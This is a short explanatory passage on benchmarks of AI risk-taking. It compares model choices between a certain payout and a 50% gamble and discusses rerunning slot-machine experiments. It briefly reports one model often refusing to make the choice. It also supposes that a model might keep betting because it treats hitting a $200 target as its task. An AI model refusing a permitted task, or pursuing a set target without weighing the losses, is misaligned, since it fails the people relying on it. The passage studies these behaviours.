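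A model can become more willing to take risks without playing a losing machine more. A player who cares only about the average payout will accept every favourable bet and refuse every unfavourable one. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that newer models increasingly choose this way. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller, certain amount. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 tokens instead of the gamble, while GPT-5.6 required about 9.5, as close to the average payout of 10 as the test could measure. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially when choosing for a person, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all.

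These results suggest that recent models would leave Lee and colleagues' slot machine without placing a bet. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested single choices with even odds, and they warn that such choices may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own over many steps. No one seems to have published a rerun of the slot machine games on the leading models of 2026. A rerun should include the target instruction, because a model that calculates the odds correctly may still keep betting if it treats reaching $200 as its task.
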